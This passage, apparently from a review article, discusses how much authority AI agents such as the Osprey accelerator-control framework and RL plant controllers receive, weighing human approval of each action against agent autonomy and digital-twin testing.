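The beam stayed about the same size throughout, as it should in a machine that is working properly.

Hellert and colleagues estimate that an expert would need a couple of hours to prepare and run such a test. The program stopped at 30 gaps in each direction, waited five seconds at each and took five measurements over about a second. The 60 stops therefore took about six minutes for one device, plus the time the magnets took to move, so most of the saving must come from finding the channels and writing the program. The paper doesn't report how long Osprey took or how often it fails, and a single successful example can't establish either.

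Osprey writes its whole plan before it acts, and an operator can edit, approve or reject each step. It needs a person's approval for anything that changes the accelerator, and the software also enforces safe operating limits. Hellert and colleagues describe the experiment as autonomous, which can be consistent with this requirement because one approval of the program covers all 60 stops. Approving them together is a sensible use of a person's time only if the operator can read the code well enough to spot a wrong channel or range.

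While Osprey is running, users can also type a short command to change how much approval it requires. The same installation could therefore have different levels of authority at different times, and an auditor would need to know which setting was in force.

Although its designers call it a multi-agent architecture, the framework looks in practice more like one planner with a changing set of tools. Like the team in DCcluster-Opt, it uses the LangGraph library. For each request, a language model selects the tools that seem relevant, and the planner receives only those. This keeps the prompt short even when the site has many tools, but a selection error could hide a tool the planner needs.

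Hellert and colleagues present Osprey as suitable for other safety-critical sites, and are extending it to the experimental stations around the accelerator. Their other worked example is a wind farm, where Osprey compares two weeks of turbine output with a standard and identifies turbines that need maintenance. This example is a tutorial with invented data, and the agents only write a report. It shows how to adapt the framework to a wind farm, but it isn't evidence that Osprey could run one.

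### Acting within limits

Controllers without language models have had more authority for years. Google's learned cooling system and Luo and colleagues' controller changed equipment settings directly, within limits that people had set.

Industrial plants have given learned controllers similar authority. In early 2022, Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and the chemical company JSR let an RL controller operate valves in a distillation process for 35 days in a row. Operators had previously adjusted those valves by hand. The plant's next owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller for regular use in 2023. As in the cooling systems, a single learned controller had a narrow task and few settings to change.

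Microsoft's agents for cloud networks can read diagnostic data without approval but can't change configurations themselves. Because their authority depends on the action, a single label for the whole system would be misleading.

### Should agents carry out their own plans?

Picault and Goubet hold that agents should assist experts without replacing them, and that a person should explicitly approve every critical action. On this view, an agent may search options and test them within set limits but shouldn't carry out the result by itself. The approach lets a company benefit from the agents' work before anyone has measured how often they fail. It also leaves a named person responsible for each decision. If the agents are unreliable, the company loses some time but doesn't damage its equipment.

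*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, by Sergio Cruzes, argues for giving agents more autonomy. Cruzes works for the network equipment company Ciena but wrote the paper independently. He argues that computing, cooling, power and network connections now depend on one another so closely that they need continuous coordination. For example, more computing produces more heat, which may require more water than the site's permit allows. In the proposed design, agents watch all these systems, decide what to do and test each decision on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the site. Other software then carries out the decision within limits that people have set. Cruzes also sees this as a matter of national independence, arguing that a country that can't observe and control its own AI infrastructure doesn't fully control its AI, whatever its data laws.

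Speed is a weaker argument for this design than it seems. The power demand of a large AI site can swing too fast for a person or a language model to respond, so ordinary automatic controls have to handle those swings either way. Over several minutes, a team of agents could help, but a person may also have time to approve a plan.

The number of decisions is a better argument for autonomy, because an operator who had to approve every round could soon stop reading the plans. Google's move to direct control is a precedent, but mainly for controllers that predict a few measurable quantities and stay within fixed limits. It is weaker support for giving autonomy to agents that can write new programs or reinterpret their goals.

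The two sides also disagree about how far to trust the digital twin. A person's approval would add little except delay if the twin reliably caught bad plans. But in tests by Rafy and Xia, many unsafe actions passed simulation when the simulator's records of the grid were wrong. An operator who checks a plan only against the same simulation would probably make the same mistake. Approval adds real protection only if the operator has another source of information, such as a separate meter or a call to the crew at the substation.

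A company could also base the agents' authority on how easy an action is to undo. It might let them defer an ordinary computing job without asking, since the job can run later, but require them to ask before cutting off a district's electricity, because restoring the supply doesn't undo the harm to someone who depended on it.
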